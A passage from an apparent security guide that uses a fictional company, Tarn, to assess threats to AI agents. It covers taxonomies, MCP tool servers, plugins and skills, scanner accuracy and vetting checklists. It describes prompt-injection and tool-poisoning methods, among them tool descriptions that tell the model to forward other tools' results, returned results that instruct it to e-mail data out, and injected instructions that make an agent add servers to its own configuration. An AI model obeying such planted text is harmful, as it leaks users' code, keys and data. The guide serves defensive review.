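| OWASP, agentic applications | Agent goal hijack (ASI01) | Tool misuse (ASI02) if the agent pays a refund; memory poisoning (ASI06) if it stores the text |
| OWASP, MCP draft | Prompt injection via contextual payloads (MCP06) | Nothing at all, unless the agent reads the mailbox through a tool server |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Tool invocation (AML.T0053); exfiltration through a tool (AML.T0086) |
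| Microsoft | Cross-domain prompt injection | Session context contamination if the text biases later steps |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Behaviour risks | Privilege risks, because the agent can read every ticket |
| Dehghantanha | Prompt and content | Data theft, safety bypass or privilege escalation as the goal |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Prompt injection and action hijacking | External content as the entry point; immediate processing as the trigger |
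| Suwansathit and colleagues | Channel input interface | Initial access, then context manipulation |

Every list has an entry that fits this e-mail. That agreement is reassuring, but it is not independent confirmation, because some of the lists share material. Dehghantanha drew on OWASP and ATLAS, and Zenity, an agent security vendor, supplied ATLAS with techniques from its own attack matrix.

The lists differ more in how they name threats than in which threats they cover. OWASP classifies the e-mail as goal hijack. Truong-Le and colleagues also have a class for manipulating goals, but it covers only attacks on how an agent chooses goals or plans tasks, so it excludes the e-mail. Microsoft's goal hijacking category covers only instructions that appear to fit the task. A company that matched incidents across the lists by the word "goal" would therefore get the wrong totals.

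The lists cover forged senders less well. Someone could write in a real customer's name and ask for that customer's refund, without hiding any instruction. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises OWASP's identity entry as agents reusing, escalating or leaking credentials and access they have inherited, which is a different problem. Dehghantanha lists fraud as a goal, but that describes the result rather than the cause. The OpenClaw study comes closest to the cause. In it, Suwansathit and colleagues traced the message-channel flaws to the recurring mistake of trusting senders based on details that people can change. Tarn should add this threat to its own review.

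Another weakness of the inbox is that the support agent reads and sends mail with the same token, so Tarn can't cancel one permission and keep the other. Most of the lists have a heading for excessive privilege, but a reviewer would find the shared token only in the inventory.

### What the rankings are worth

OWASP's agentic list is based on expert judgement. OWASP (2025) gathered input from more than 100 people, and a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the result. This process makes a serious omission less likely, but it doesn't show that the first entry causes more harm than the fifth.

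OWASP did use incident data for a different list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers all software built on language models. OWASP (2026) says it tested the experts' views against thousands of real incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a software security vendor that interviewed the project's founder, Steve Wilson, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers to read the records, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

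Prompt injection stayed first on OWASP's list, though it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says that companies defend hard against injection, so few clear cases reach a public database. This may be right, but the count would also be low if victims failed to notice attacks, if the databases recorded the stolen data but not the injection that led to it, or if practitioners overrate the danger. The incident data can't show which explanation is correct, so the first-place ranking rests essentially on a vote.

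The evidence for ranking excessive agency highly is stronger. OWASP uses this term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. The threat rose from sixth place to third, and Invicti, another security vendor, reports that the vote and the incidents matched most clearly for this threat. That is a better reason for Tarn to limit the refund tool than any single expert's ranking.

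Truong-Le and colleagues screened 186 sources, kept 98 and identified 284 distinct attacks. Attacks on tools and MCP rank first by number of attacks, with 70 from 21 papers, but prompt injection appears in more papers, with 57 attacks from 38. The counts also depend on how coders separate one attack from the next. Before reconciling their work, the two coders had listed 280 and 251 attacks, and only 164 appeared on both lists. For the matched attacks with complete entries, they chose the same class 79% of the time. The classes are therefore more dependable than the totals, and Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their frequencies do not measure how common or severe attacks are in practice.

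Red-team results are good evidence that skilled attackers can make an attack work against the systems they tested, but they don't reliably indicate how often criminals use it. Neither does a technique's inclusion in ATLAS, because techniques can enter the catalogue through published research.

### Choosing a list for the job

OWASP's agentic list is the best starting point for a design review because it is short enough to apply to every connection. Tarn should add the MCP draft for the coding agent's outside tool server, and the government agencies' five groups to cover accidents that happen without an attacker.

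For testing, Microsoft's list is more useful, since testers have used many of its entries against deployed agents. Microsoft recommends making four tests mandatory for any agent that handles production data or outside content: visual attacks, session context contamination, capability disclosure and goal hijacking. Truong-Le and colleagues record entry point and trigger in separate fields, which helps with writing test cases. In their data, 31 of 34 attacks on memory or stored documents take effect only when the agent later retrieves the planted text, so a tester who sends one e-mail and checks the reply would miss them.

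Their survey also found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack. Researchers had tested only 278 of these links and found strong protection in 32. Tarn therefore still has to test any control that a list recommends.

ATLAS suits incident reports because its techniques can describe an attack step by step. Tarn could report the theft of the customer record as an indirect prompt injection, followed by a tool invocation and exfiltration through a tool. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a vendor's guide, notes that ATLAS data is available in a standard machine-readable format, so security software can import it. In February, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw this way to find the techniques that attackers relied on, because a defence against one of them might stop several attacks. Dehghantanha found no direct ATLAS equivalent for an attack that spreads from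 agent to agent, so a report on one also needs a plain description.

Any code that Tarn records should include the list's edition, because the numbering can change. Dehghantanha's mapping uses LLM06 for excessive agency, which was sixth on OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications. In the 2026 order given by SC Media, unbounded consumption (excessive computing use or cost) is sixth.

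## Checking tool servers and the APIs behind them

A tool server can bring in hostile text, run faulty code and misuse a credential, all through one connection. Tarn has one server from an outside publisher, which its coding agent uses to fetch web pages (row 6 of the inventory). The developer who installed it has left, so somebody has to check it from scratch.

### An MCP session, step by step

Before a session begins, the host (the application the agent runs in) either connects to a remote server at a web address or starts a local one by running a command from its configuration file. A local server's code runs with the user's permissions before the model has read anything. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a start-up command that runs a server in a container but gives the container access to the whole disk. A poorly secured server may also accept connections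 from the entire network, so anyone in the office can call its tools.

Until July 2026, every session opened with an initialisation handshake in which host and server exchanged protocol versions and features. A hostile server could use this step to present a misleading name, such as "official-paypal-server" when PayPal's real server is called "paypal-mcp-server". Over the web, the server also issued a session number that the host had to send with every later request.

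The revision of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake and the session number. Each request now carries the protocol version and the host's details, as Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* explains, and a host can request the server's features separately. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, written for the security vendor Akamai, expected this to end the hijacking of protocol sessions. A server that must keep information between calls now issues a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary input, according to Model Context Protocol's change list (2026). A server that doesn't check who is presenting a handle could let one customer open another's work. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision leaves more of the security work to developers. Some older functions have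 a twelve-month phase-out, so Tarn should check which version its server uses.

One check is to list the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and inputs, and the host passes them to the model, which can't compare them with the code. In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model in a tool's description. The attack can work without the tool running. *MCP-DPT* (2026) cites an experiment in which poisoned descriptions alone achieved high success rates.

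A tool's description can influence how the model uses other servers. Zhao and colleagues built a tool and wrote in its description that the model should call it after every other tool and pass it their results for a "security check". If Tarn's coding agent loaded such a tool, it could send the company's code to the tool's publisher even if the repository connection had no flaw. A hostile server can also imitate a trusted tool's name or request information it doesn't need. A reviewer therefore has to read all of an agent's tool descriptions together.

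A publisher can also change a description after a company has approved it, which researchers call a rug pull. Some start-up commands fetch the newest release at every launch, and the publisher of a remote server can change the server at any time. The July revision has a rule against tool lists varying from one connection to the next, but a hostile publisher can ignore it. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* notes that hosts may now keep a copy of the list for a period the server sets, so a changed description may not reach the agent at once. To catch later changes, a company needs a record of the text it approved.

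**Call a tool.** The host sends the inputs that the model has written. A hostile tool can do its job and quietly copy those inputs elsewhere. A careless one trusts them too much, which leads to faults that web developers have known for decades:

- In command injection, the server builds an operating-system command out of an input, so an attacker who controls the input can add a command.
- SQL injection does the same to a database query. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found this fault in a document-search server, whose maintainer has since fixed it.
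- In server-side request forgery, the attacker gets the server to fetch an internal address that outsiders can't reach. A common target is the address where a cloud machine collects its credentials.

Padilla reports request forgery in epwforge, a server with a tool that fetched any address. A request for the credentials address took 11.9 seconds, while one for a comparison address took 0.3 seconds. The delay suggests that the server tried the credentials address, but Padilla didn't retrieve the response, so the test doesn't prove that an attacker could have obtained credentials. The fix limited the tool to approved domains.

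An attacker can exploit these faults without direct access to the server. A hidden instruction in a web page can cause the model to write the harmful input, which the server then receives from a trusted agent.

The API, the interface through which the server reaches a service such as a customer database, may not detect the problem either. If the server calls the API with one powerful credential, the API can't identify the person who started the request. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that servers commonly reuse a stored authorisation no matter who makes the next call, a flaw known as the confused deputy problem.

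**Returned results** can carry malicious instructions. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a memo tool saved the memo as requested, but its result contained an instruction for the model to e-mail the text to an outside address. Carelessly written servers can also leak keys in their error messages.

### Twelve kinds of malicious server

Zhao and colleagues divided attacks by malicious servers into twelve types and built a working server for each. They ran most of them in up to ten combinations of three hosts and five models, with 15 attempts per combination. In the table, a resource is data that a server offers, and a prompt is a ready-made request that a user can select.

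| Part of the server | What the attacker controls | Success rate, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Whole server | Name and description | 66.7% to 100% |
| Whole server | Start-up settings | 100% |
| Whole server | Start-up code | 100% |
| Tools | Description | 0% to 100% |
| Tools | Code | 100% |
| Tools | Results | 100% |
| Resources | Description | 13.3% to 100% (five models, tested separately) |
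| Resources | Code | 100% |
| Resources | Contents | 0% to 100% |
| Prompts | Description | Not measured, because the target is a person |
| Prompts | Code | 100% |
| Prompts | Text | 0% to 100% |

The models date from 2024 and 2025. The best current ones would probably resist more attacks that rely on misleading text, but better models would not help against harmful code or start-up settings.

The host also affects whether an attack succeeds. GPT-4o obeyed the poisoned tool description every time in a simple host called fast-agent and never in the Cursor editor. When the researchers gave fast-agent Cursor's standing instructions, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%. That is a large effect for an easy change, though the result comes from one attack.

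They also generated 120 malicious servers, ten of each type, and ran two open-source scanners on them. mcp-scan caught only 4 of the 120, all of which had poisoned tool descriptions. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which has a language model read the code, did better. It caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code, but only four with poisoned tool descriptions and two with malicious results. Both scanners may have improved since 2025.

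A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a server is safe. Scanning can also cause harm, because mcp-scan has to start the server, and any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. Human judgement is also unreliable. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites user studies in which many people struggled to identify malicious servers.

### Two measurements of servers on the internet

Zhao and colleagues wrote their own malicious servers, so their results don't measure the safety of servers already in use. Two 2026 studies tested servers that anyone can reach over the internet.

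| | Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | Padilla, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where they looked | Two search engines for internet-connected systems | Eleven sources, including registries, code hosts and certificate records |
| Candidates | 28,715 | Up to 4,110 in each of four runs |
| Confirmed live servers | 7,973 | 640 |
| No login needed | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.55%) | 106 of 464 in the third run (22.8%) |
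| Used OAuth | 2,428 of 7,973 (30.45%) | 34 of 414 tested (8.2%) |
| Flaws found in further tests | 325 in 119 servers | 68 in 414 servers |

Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. These servers weren't necessarily open to everyone, because a server can require a fixed key instead. Padilla later conflates lacking OAuth with lacking authentication by calling 91.8% the rate of "unauthenticated servers".

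Padilla's method probably explains part of the gap in reported OAuth use. Padilla counted a server as live only if it completed the handshake, and did not test servers that returned a login error, which removed many well-protected servers from the sample. Zhou and colleagues' figure is the better estimate for public servers in general, partly because their sample is more than ten times as large.

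A server that requires no login isn't always dangerous. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of these servers, and most appeared to be tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One, however, belonged to a company's customer-records system. The company had meant it for internal use, but it gave anyone access to more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

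Servers that require a login can also be unsafe. All 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in depth had at least one flaw. The most common, found in 114 of them, let anyone register a new application with any return address. An attacker can register an application with their own return address and send a victim its login link. When the victim logs in on the genuine page, the server sends the login code to the attacker, who may then be able to take over the account. The 119 servers are not a random sample, because all of them allowed automatic registration, where this flaw occurs, and the researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls.

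Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands without a login, based largely on the tools' names and descriptions. Padilla worked alone and checked the 68 reported flaws by hand. At the time of writing, 49 of those flaws were still confidential, so other researchers could not yet verify them. The finding that 193 of 464 servers had disappeared three days later is easier to accept, so a check of a remote server can go out of date within a week.

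Studies of code repositories give different figures because they count different things. Zhou and colleagues cite one that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. That kind of count gives a project nobody runs the same weight as one with thousands of users. Many projects are also meant to run locally, where a missing login is normal. A live test can show whether a running server needs a login, which source code can't settle, but it can miss flaws that a reader of the code would find. Neither internet study covers local servers or those inside company networks. None of these percentages gives the chance that Tarn's server is flawed.

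### The dispute over start-up commands

On 15 April 2026 the security vendor OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a report on how hosts start local servers. According to the report, MCP's official software libraries run whatever command the configuration contains. If the command doesn't start a tool server, the library returns an error, but only after running the command. OX called this a design flaw because every product built on the libraries inherits it and the libraries don't warn developers.

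Anthropic, which created MCP, replied that this behaviour was expected. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes its statement that it did not consider this a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain, whose agent framework passes commands on in the same way, also called the behaviour expected. According to OX in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, Anthropic held that developers are responsible for checking the input.

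Anthropic's argument is sound for someone setting up their own laptop. Starting a local server means running a program, and a person who can edit the configuration file can usually run programs anyway. The argument fails when a stranger can supply the command. OX Security found this in several products:

- Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote connections on its settings page, but its servers also accepted start-up commands. OX ran a command on Letta's live systems.
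- Langflow, with its open login, let strangers add a start-up command through its settings, and more than 915 copies were reachable from the internet.
- In the Windsurf editor, the agent could change its own configuration file. An injected instruction could add a server, and Windsurf ran its command without asking the user.

Windsurf is the clearest counterexample to the claim about user permission. Of the five editors OX names, it was the only one in which the attack needed no action from the user, so other makers had built a permission step on the same protocol.

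OX listed LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched. It listed GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz and Windsurf as reported but not patched, and Upsonic as having issued a warning. Searching for these flaws by product name is more reliable than searching by CVE number, because OX's table lists the same number for Bisheng and Jaaz.

OX ran commands on six live services, which is good evidence that the problem is real. Its estimates of scale, 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, are much less informative. Downloading the library doesn't necessarily let a stranger supply a command to it.

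flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a commentator's blog post, lists the four remedies OX proposed:

- start servers only from a fixed declaration;
- block high-risk programs;
- make developers switch on a "dangerous mode" before a command can contain changing input;
- have marketplaces require signed declarations from verified developers.

OX's own work shows the limits of restricting which programs can run. Flowise, another agent builder, already allowed only certain programs, but OX bypassed the restriction by using an option in one of them. The "dangerous mode" would not stop a determined attacker either, but it would have warned developers who didn't know about the risk.

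OX also submitted a harmless proof-of-concept server to eleven marketplaces, and nine accepted it. Xakep, a Russian security magazine, reports that some of the nine have hundreds of thousands of visitors a month. The result supports the caution about public registries, though it doesn't show how many developers would have installed the server.

Xakep also reports that Anthropic changed its security policy a week after OX first contacted it, adding advice to use such start-up connections with caution. OX said this fixed nothing. Anthropic had donated MCP to a Linux Foundation subsidiary in 2025, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*, so the protocol's future no longer depends on Anthropic alone. The July revision removes sessions and the handshake, but a host can still run a harmful start-up command. Tarn should therefore treat its MCP configuration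 files as programs, let only named people change them and deny its agents permission to write to them.

### Local or remote

A local server can read whatever its user can read, unless Tarn restricts it, but Tarn can inspect the code, freeze the version and run the server without opening it to the network. A remote server's code can't read the laptop's files, but the publisher receives everything the agent sends and can change the server without Tarn's knowledge.

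A remote server makes sense when its operator already holds the data. Tarn's mail provider, for example, learns little new by running the mail server. For private files, it is usually better to run a local server in a container that can reach only the necessary folder and has no internet access. A server from an unknown publisher is a bad choice whether it runs remotely or locally.

### Checks before connecting a server

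Tarn can use the same order for every new server, starting with the checks that don't require running it. (Malicious packages need further checks of their own.)

1. Start from the website of the company whose service the server connects to, and follow its link to the server. A marketplace search can lead to an imitation.
2. Read the start-up command. It should name a fixed version, give access only to the folders the server needs and contain no option that fetches newer releases.
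3. Read all the tool descriptions and inputs, alongside those of the agent's other servers.
4. Compare the descriptions with the code. Weibo Zhao recommended this in Help Net Security's *When trusted AI connections turn hostile*. If the code of a remote server is closed, Tarn can only compare the descriptions with what the server does.
5. Run the server in an isolated environment with invented data and a temporary credential. Request the tool list, call each tool and request the list again.
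6. Call the server without a credential, then use one test account to ask for another's data. The server should refuse both requests.
7. On a copy that Tarn controls, or with the operator's permission, try harmless versions of the ordinary API faults, such as asking a fetching tool for an internal test page.

Signs that justify rejecting a server straight away include a description that tells the model how to use other tools, a demand for access to the whole disk, a tool list that changes without notice, and traffic to an unexplained address. Other signs point more to carelessness than to malice. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that 72 of their 119 servers had a login page that doesn't show where the login code will go. This is a real weakness, but Tarn can report it to the operator and wait for a fix before connecting anything sensitive.

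Tarn's page-fetching server fails the second check because its own version is pinned but the versions of the packages it depends on are not. It may also fail the seventh, since it runs on a laptop inside the company network and fetches whatever address the agent gives it. Tarn should block internal addresses in the network settings of the server's container. A filter that only checks the address as written is not enough, because an attacker can point an ordinary-looking domain name at an internal machine.

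## Checking plugins and skills before they are installed

A skill can change what an agent does without adding a tool server or any other program. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex have since adopted it. Suppose a developer at Tarn wants the coding agent to write release notes, and finds a skill for this on a public marketplace.

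### How a skill reaches the model

The only required file in a skill folder is `SKILL.md`. It has a short header with a name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The author may add scripts and reference documents. Authors publish a skill by uploading the folder to a marketplace or public repository, and users install it by copying the folder to where the agent looks for skills.

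The agent first sees only each skill's name and description. When a request seems to match a description, the agent loads the full instructions into its context and may then run the scripts or open the other files. An author who writes a very broad description can therefore get the instructions loaded during tasks unrelated to release notes.

A plugin can bundle skills with the settings for tool servers, so someone who installs one for a single skill may also be connecting a tool server, which needs its own checks. OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and two other companies published a common format for such bundles, Agent Plugins 1.0, on 6 August 2026, according to the blog post *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026).

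### Harm without malicious code

A skill can do harm even if its folder contains no program. The agent can already use files, a command shell and logged-in accounts, so a one-sentence instruction to copy a configuration file into the release notes could publish a key. Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, notes that a malicious skill needs no conventional exploit because it works through the agent's own authenticated sessions.

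A hostile skill is a form of indirect prompt injection that is harder for a model to resist. A model can learn to distrust commands in a customer's e-mail, which should contain none, but a skill consists of commands that the agent is supposed to follow. According to the same blog post, *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* tested 2,826 hostile skill files, and about 96% of the attacks worked on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code. These are researchers' own attacks on two products, so the rates don't measure how many published skills are hostile.

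Like a skill, an ordinary software package can imitate a trusted name, depend on other packages and change in an update. But a package's code does the same thing whenever it gets the same input, and a scanner can compare that code with known malware. The effect of a skill's text depends on the model that interprets it and on what the agent can reach. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, unless the user turns on Claude Code's isolation modes.

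Permissions also work differently for skills than for phone apps. A phone app has to ask for access to the camera, and the phone blocks it otherwise. A skill's header can list "allowed tools", but in at least one major agent this list only removes the confirmation prompts for the tools it names (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Maliciousness*). The agent can still call every other tool, so reviewers can't rely on the list to limit a skill's access.

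### The ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw and its skill marketplace, ClawHub, became hugely popular at the end of January 2026. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus vendor Antiy. Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts, one of which uploaded 354 skills, added 386 more in total. The security vendor Koi (2026) disclosed the attack the next day and named the main campaign ClawHavoc.

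The attackers wrote professional-looking documentation, often 500 to 700 lines long. In the prerequisites section, they disguised malware as a helper program that users had to install for the skill to work. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive on GitHub, with the password beside it. The password kept antivirus software from scanning the archive's contents. Mac users got a page with a command to paste into the terminal, which downloaded the malware from the attackers' server. The skill folder contained only text and a link, so there was little for a malware scan to detect.

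The Windows program recorded keystrokes and could capture keys and passwords. The Mac program was Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals system and browser passwords, more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, Telegram chats, SSH keys (used to log in to servers) and personal documents. Over a hundred of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools and 57 as YouTube tools. Others used misspellings of ClawHub's name, and 17 claimed to connect to Google Workspace, which an office like Tarn's might well have wanted.

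Six of the malicious skills that Koi found worked differently from the rest. Two offered a working search of a betting market, with one malicious line of code among hundreds of harmless ones. That line ran when the user searched and gave the attacker remote control of the machine, so a reviewer who read only the installation steps would have missed it. A weather skill sent the attacker the agent's configuration file, which holds keys for paid AI services. The other three used a fake login tool.

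By 3 February the OpenClaw community had removed many of the skills by hand. ClawHub added a report button and now hides any skill that more than two users report. On 5 February Antiy still found 60 packages from one of the accounts online, with 14,285 downloads in total. Not every download means a victim, since most users would also have had to follow the fake instructions.

### Why the counts differ

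Two more teams examined ClawHub in the same period. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security vendor Snyk published *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* on 5 February. *ClawdPwned* (2026) was an academic audit.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | Out of | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | 2,857 | Skills on the marketplace, findings checked by a researcher |
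| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | No matching total | Packages in the marketplace's history, including deleted ones |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 5 February | 76 | 3,984 | Flagged skills that staff had time to confirm by hand |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | Over 10,700 | All its findings so far, as the marketplace grew |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | 49 | 2,556 | Skills judged "likely malicious" |

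The counts of 341 and 1,184 come from separate investigations by Koi and Antiy, though people often report them as one rising total. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), for example, attributes the larger number to a widening investigation, but Antiy published 1,184 eleven days before Koi reached 824. The gap probably comes mostly from the deleted packages. Two accounts had uploaded 90% of Antiy's total, so that figure reflects a few very active attackers more than the marketplace.

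The share of malicious skills depends on the total used. Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled in two weeks, but their share fell from 12% to under 8% because the marketplace had nearly quadrupled. Dividing Antiy's count of 1,184 by the 3,498 skills left after the clean-up would give a meaningless 34%, because that total excludes the skills that were removed.

### A package that turned malicious in an update

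Checking a package once would not have caught postmark-mcp, which came to light in September 2025. This tool server on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, let agents send e-mail through the Postmark service, but Postmark had not published it. The first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every message to an address the package's author controlled. Users noticed nothing because their mail still arrived.

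A careful reviewer could have approved version 1.0.15. It would have helped to pin the version, so that the new line never reached the agent, and to compare each new release with the old one before accepting it. Checking the package against Postmark's own website would have raised suspicion earlier. Removing a package from npm doesn't remove it from machines that already run it, so users also had to uninstall it and replace any passwords or keys that had been in the emails.

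Some skills can change without an update. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills depended on remote content that a reviewer couldn't verify, such as scripts or instructions fetched while the agent runs. One, from the social network Moltbook, included instructions to check the site regularly and download new ones. A reviewer who reads the skill's folder sees only the site's address, and whoever controls the site can give new instructions to every agent that has the skill.

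Dependencies create a similar weakness. In the sample that Pandey and colleagues studied, 2,871 listings declared a dependency, and 2,830 of them left at least one dependency without a fixed version.

### Malicious, vulnerable and over-privileged skills

Headline rates often combine three problems that need different responses. A malicious skill's author means harm, and Tarn should reject the skill. A vulnerable skill's author made an honest mistake, such as printing a password where others can read it, and somebody can fix it. An over-privileged skill uses more authority than its task needs, so Tarn should cut its access. A release-notes skill that reads every file on the laptop would be over-privileged even if its author were honest and its code had no bugs.

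The most quoted rate comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (January 2026), in which Liu, Wang and colleagues analysed 31,132 of the 42,447 skills they had collected. They found at least one vulnerability pattern in 26.1% of the analysed skills and signs of malicious intent in about one in twenty. Reports that "a quarter of skills are dangerous" treat the vulnerability rate as if it were the rate of malicious intent.

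Pandey and colleagues treated the problems separately when they scanned 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp, in July and August 2026. They left out the most popular skills and those nobody used. Xiong and Zhang of Monash University measured all 65,175 skills that ClawHub listed in June (*After the Party*, 2026).

| Study | Sample | Signs of malice | Weaknesses or wide access |
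|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, January | 31,132 skills | About 5% | 26.1% had a vulnerability pattern |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February | 3,984 skills | 76 confirmed (1.9%) | 13.4% had a finding rated critical, malicious ones included |
| Xiong and Zhang, September | 65,175 listings | Not estimated | 85% of readable skills mentioned a privileged capability |
| Pandey and colleagues, October | 6,309 listings | 5.4% | 26% had high or critical exposure; 70% had at least one elevated capability |

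The 85% is the least alarming of these figures because Xiong and Zhang searched the text for patterns that many harmless skills contain, such as a web address or a shell command.

The 5.4% figure also calls for caution. About a third of the listings with any sign of malice were hacking tools openly offered as such. Pandey and two co-authors work for Metano Labs, which makes the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated the scanner. They read 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had passed and found none malicious. With a sample of that size, up to about 2.1% of the passed skills could still be malicious, which would add about 125 skills to the 338 that the scanner flagged.

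Their most useful finding is that 1,306 of the 1,621 listings with high or critical exposure had a benign verdict. A marketplace that screens only for malice would let all of these through. High exposure isn't always excessive, since a skill for deploying software needs powerful access. A scanner can't tell whether a skill has too much access without knowing what Tarn wants it for.

Skill authors' declarations rarely help. Only 770 of 6,061 readable headers listed any allowed tools, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. The format also has no field for credentials, which a reviewer would most want to know about.

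### Why scanners disagree

ClawHub shows results from three scanners beside its skills. Xiong and Zhang found 61,990 skills with usable results from all three. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these skills, but all three agreed on only 446 of those flagged.

To find out which scanner was right, the researchers drew 180 skills from the 276 whose files they could match exactly to an archived copy. Two people with security experience labelled them without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that called for human review, so a flagged skill was not necessarily malicious.

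| Scanner | What it examines | Share of problem skills it caught | Share of its flags that people upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | The meaning of the skill's text | 61% | 67% |
| Static analysis | Suspicious patterns in text and code | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | Files, using many antivirus engines | 25% | 51% |

Human reviewers still found a concern in 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The pool is small and includes only skills unchanged since March, so these rates may not hold for the whole marketplace. They are still the best available because the researchers compared the scanners with human judgement.

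In *ClawHub Security Signals*, a June comparison covering 67,453 skills, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) explain much of the disagreement between scanners. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, one of the scanners tested. SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions and declared capabilities, whereas VirusTotal looks for known malware in files. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review called malicious, VirusTotal flagged 73% and SkillSpector 7%. Of those it called only suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%. The review uses a language model that is given the scanners' results, so its verdicts are not an independent test of the scanners' accuracy.

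Rejecting skills by a majority vote of scanners would work badly. Koc and colleagues' figures imply that two or more scanners flagged at most 34 of the 206 malicious skills, so a rule that needed two votes would have let through at least 172. Rejecting every skill with at least one flag would have thrown out more than half of the marketplace.

Tarn should therefore look at the reason for each flag:

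- If VirusTotal reports malware, nobody installs the skill until someone has identified the file and explained the result.
- A static finding points to a particular line, which a reviewer can read.
- A warning about excessive access calls for a comparison with the task. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that copies meeting notes to local files using the user's existing login. It received the maximum risk score of 100, and ClawHub's review still called it clean, because it openly does what it promises.

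If the reviewer can't explain why a skill was flagged, they can usually reject it without losing much. Many skills are a page or two of instructions, and Tarn can write its own.

### Vetting a skill, step by step

1. **Publisher.** Find the skill through the publisher's own website or repository, and look at what else the account has uploaded. Popularity is poor evidence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate download counts, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a July 2026 campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it. A known author helps, but Koc and colleagues found poorly disclosed remote-control features in a skill by an OpenClaw maintainer.
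2. **Source.** Get the complete folder and open every file. Pandey and colleagues found skills with a setup script that changes the agent's permanent configuration, although no instruction mentions the script. Reject encrypted archives and programs that come without source code.
3. **Permissions.** Write down what the task needs before reading what the skill requests. Delete any pre-approved tool that isn't on the list, and pay special attention to a skill that can both read credentials and send data out. Pandey and colleagues found 397 of these in their sample, few enough for a marketplace to read by hand.
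4. **Instructions.** Read them as code, asking of each sentence what the agent would do if it obeyed with Tarn's credentials. Stop at anything that downloads a program, turns off a security setting, fetches further instructions or keeps something from the user.
5. **Version.** Copy the approved folder into Tarn's own repository, record its fingerprint, fix the versions of its dependencies and switch off automatic updates. Review the differences before accepting a new release.
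6. **Trial.** Run the skill on an isolated machine with invented data and fake credentials, and log the files, programs and network addresses it uses. Try several requests, including some that should not trigger it.

A trial run in which nothing suspicious happens is weak evidence that a plugin or skill is safe, so the reading in steps 2 to 4 matters more. Pandey and colleagues judged half of the listings they studied capable of running shell commands, but saw only about one in twelve do so in a single test session.

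At Tarn, the release-notes skill only needs to read the repository's history and write one file. Suppose the reviewer finds that its header also pre-approves shell commands, and that a bundled script sends the draft to an outside website for formatting. The script may be well intentioned, but it would reveal unreleased products to whoever runs the website. Tarn can delete the script and the pre-approval, keep the instructions, and run the trial on what remains.

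### Approved lists and open marketplaces

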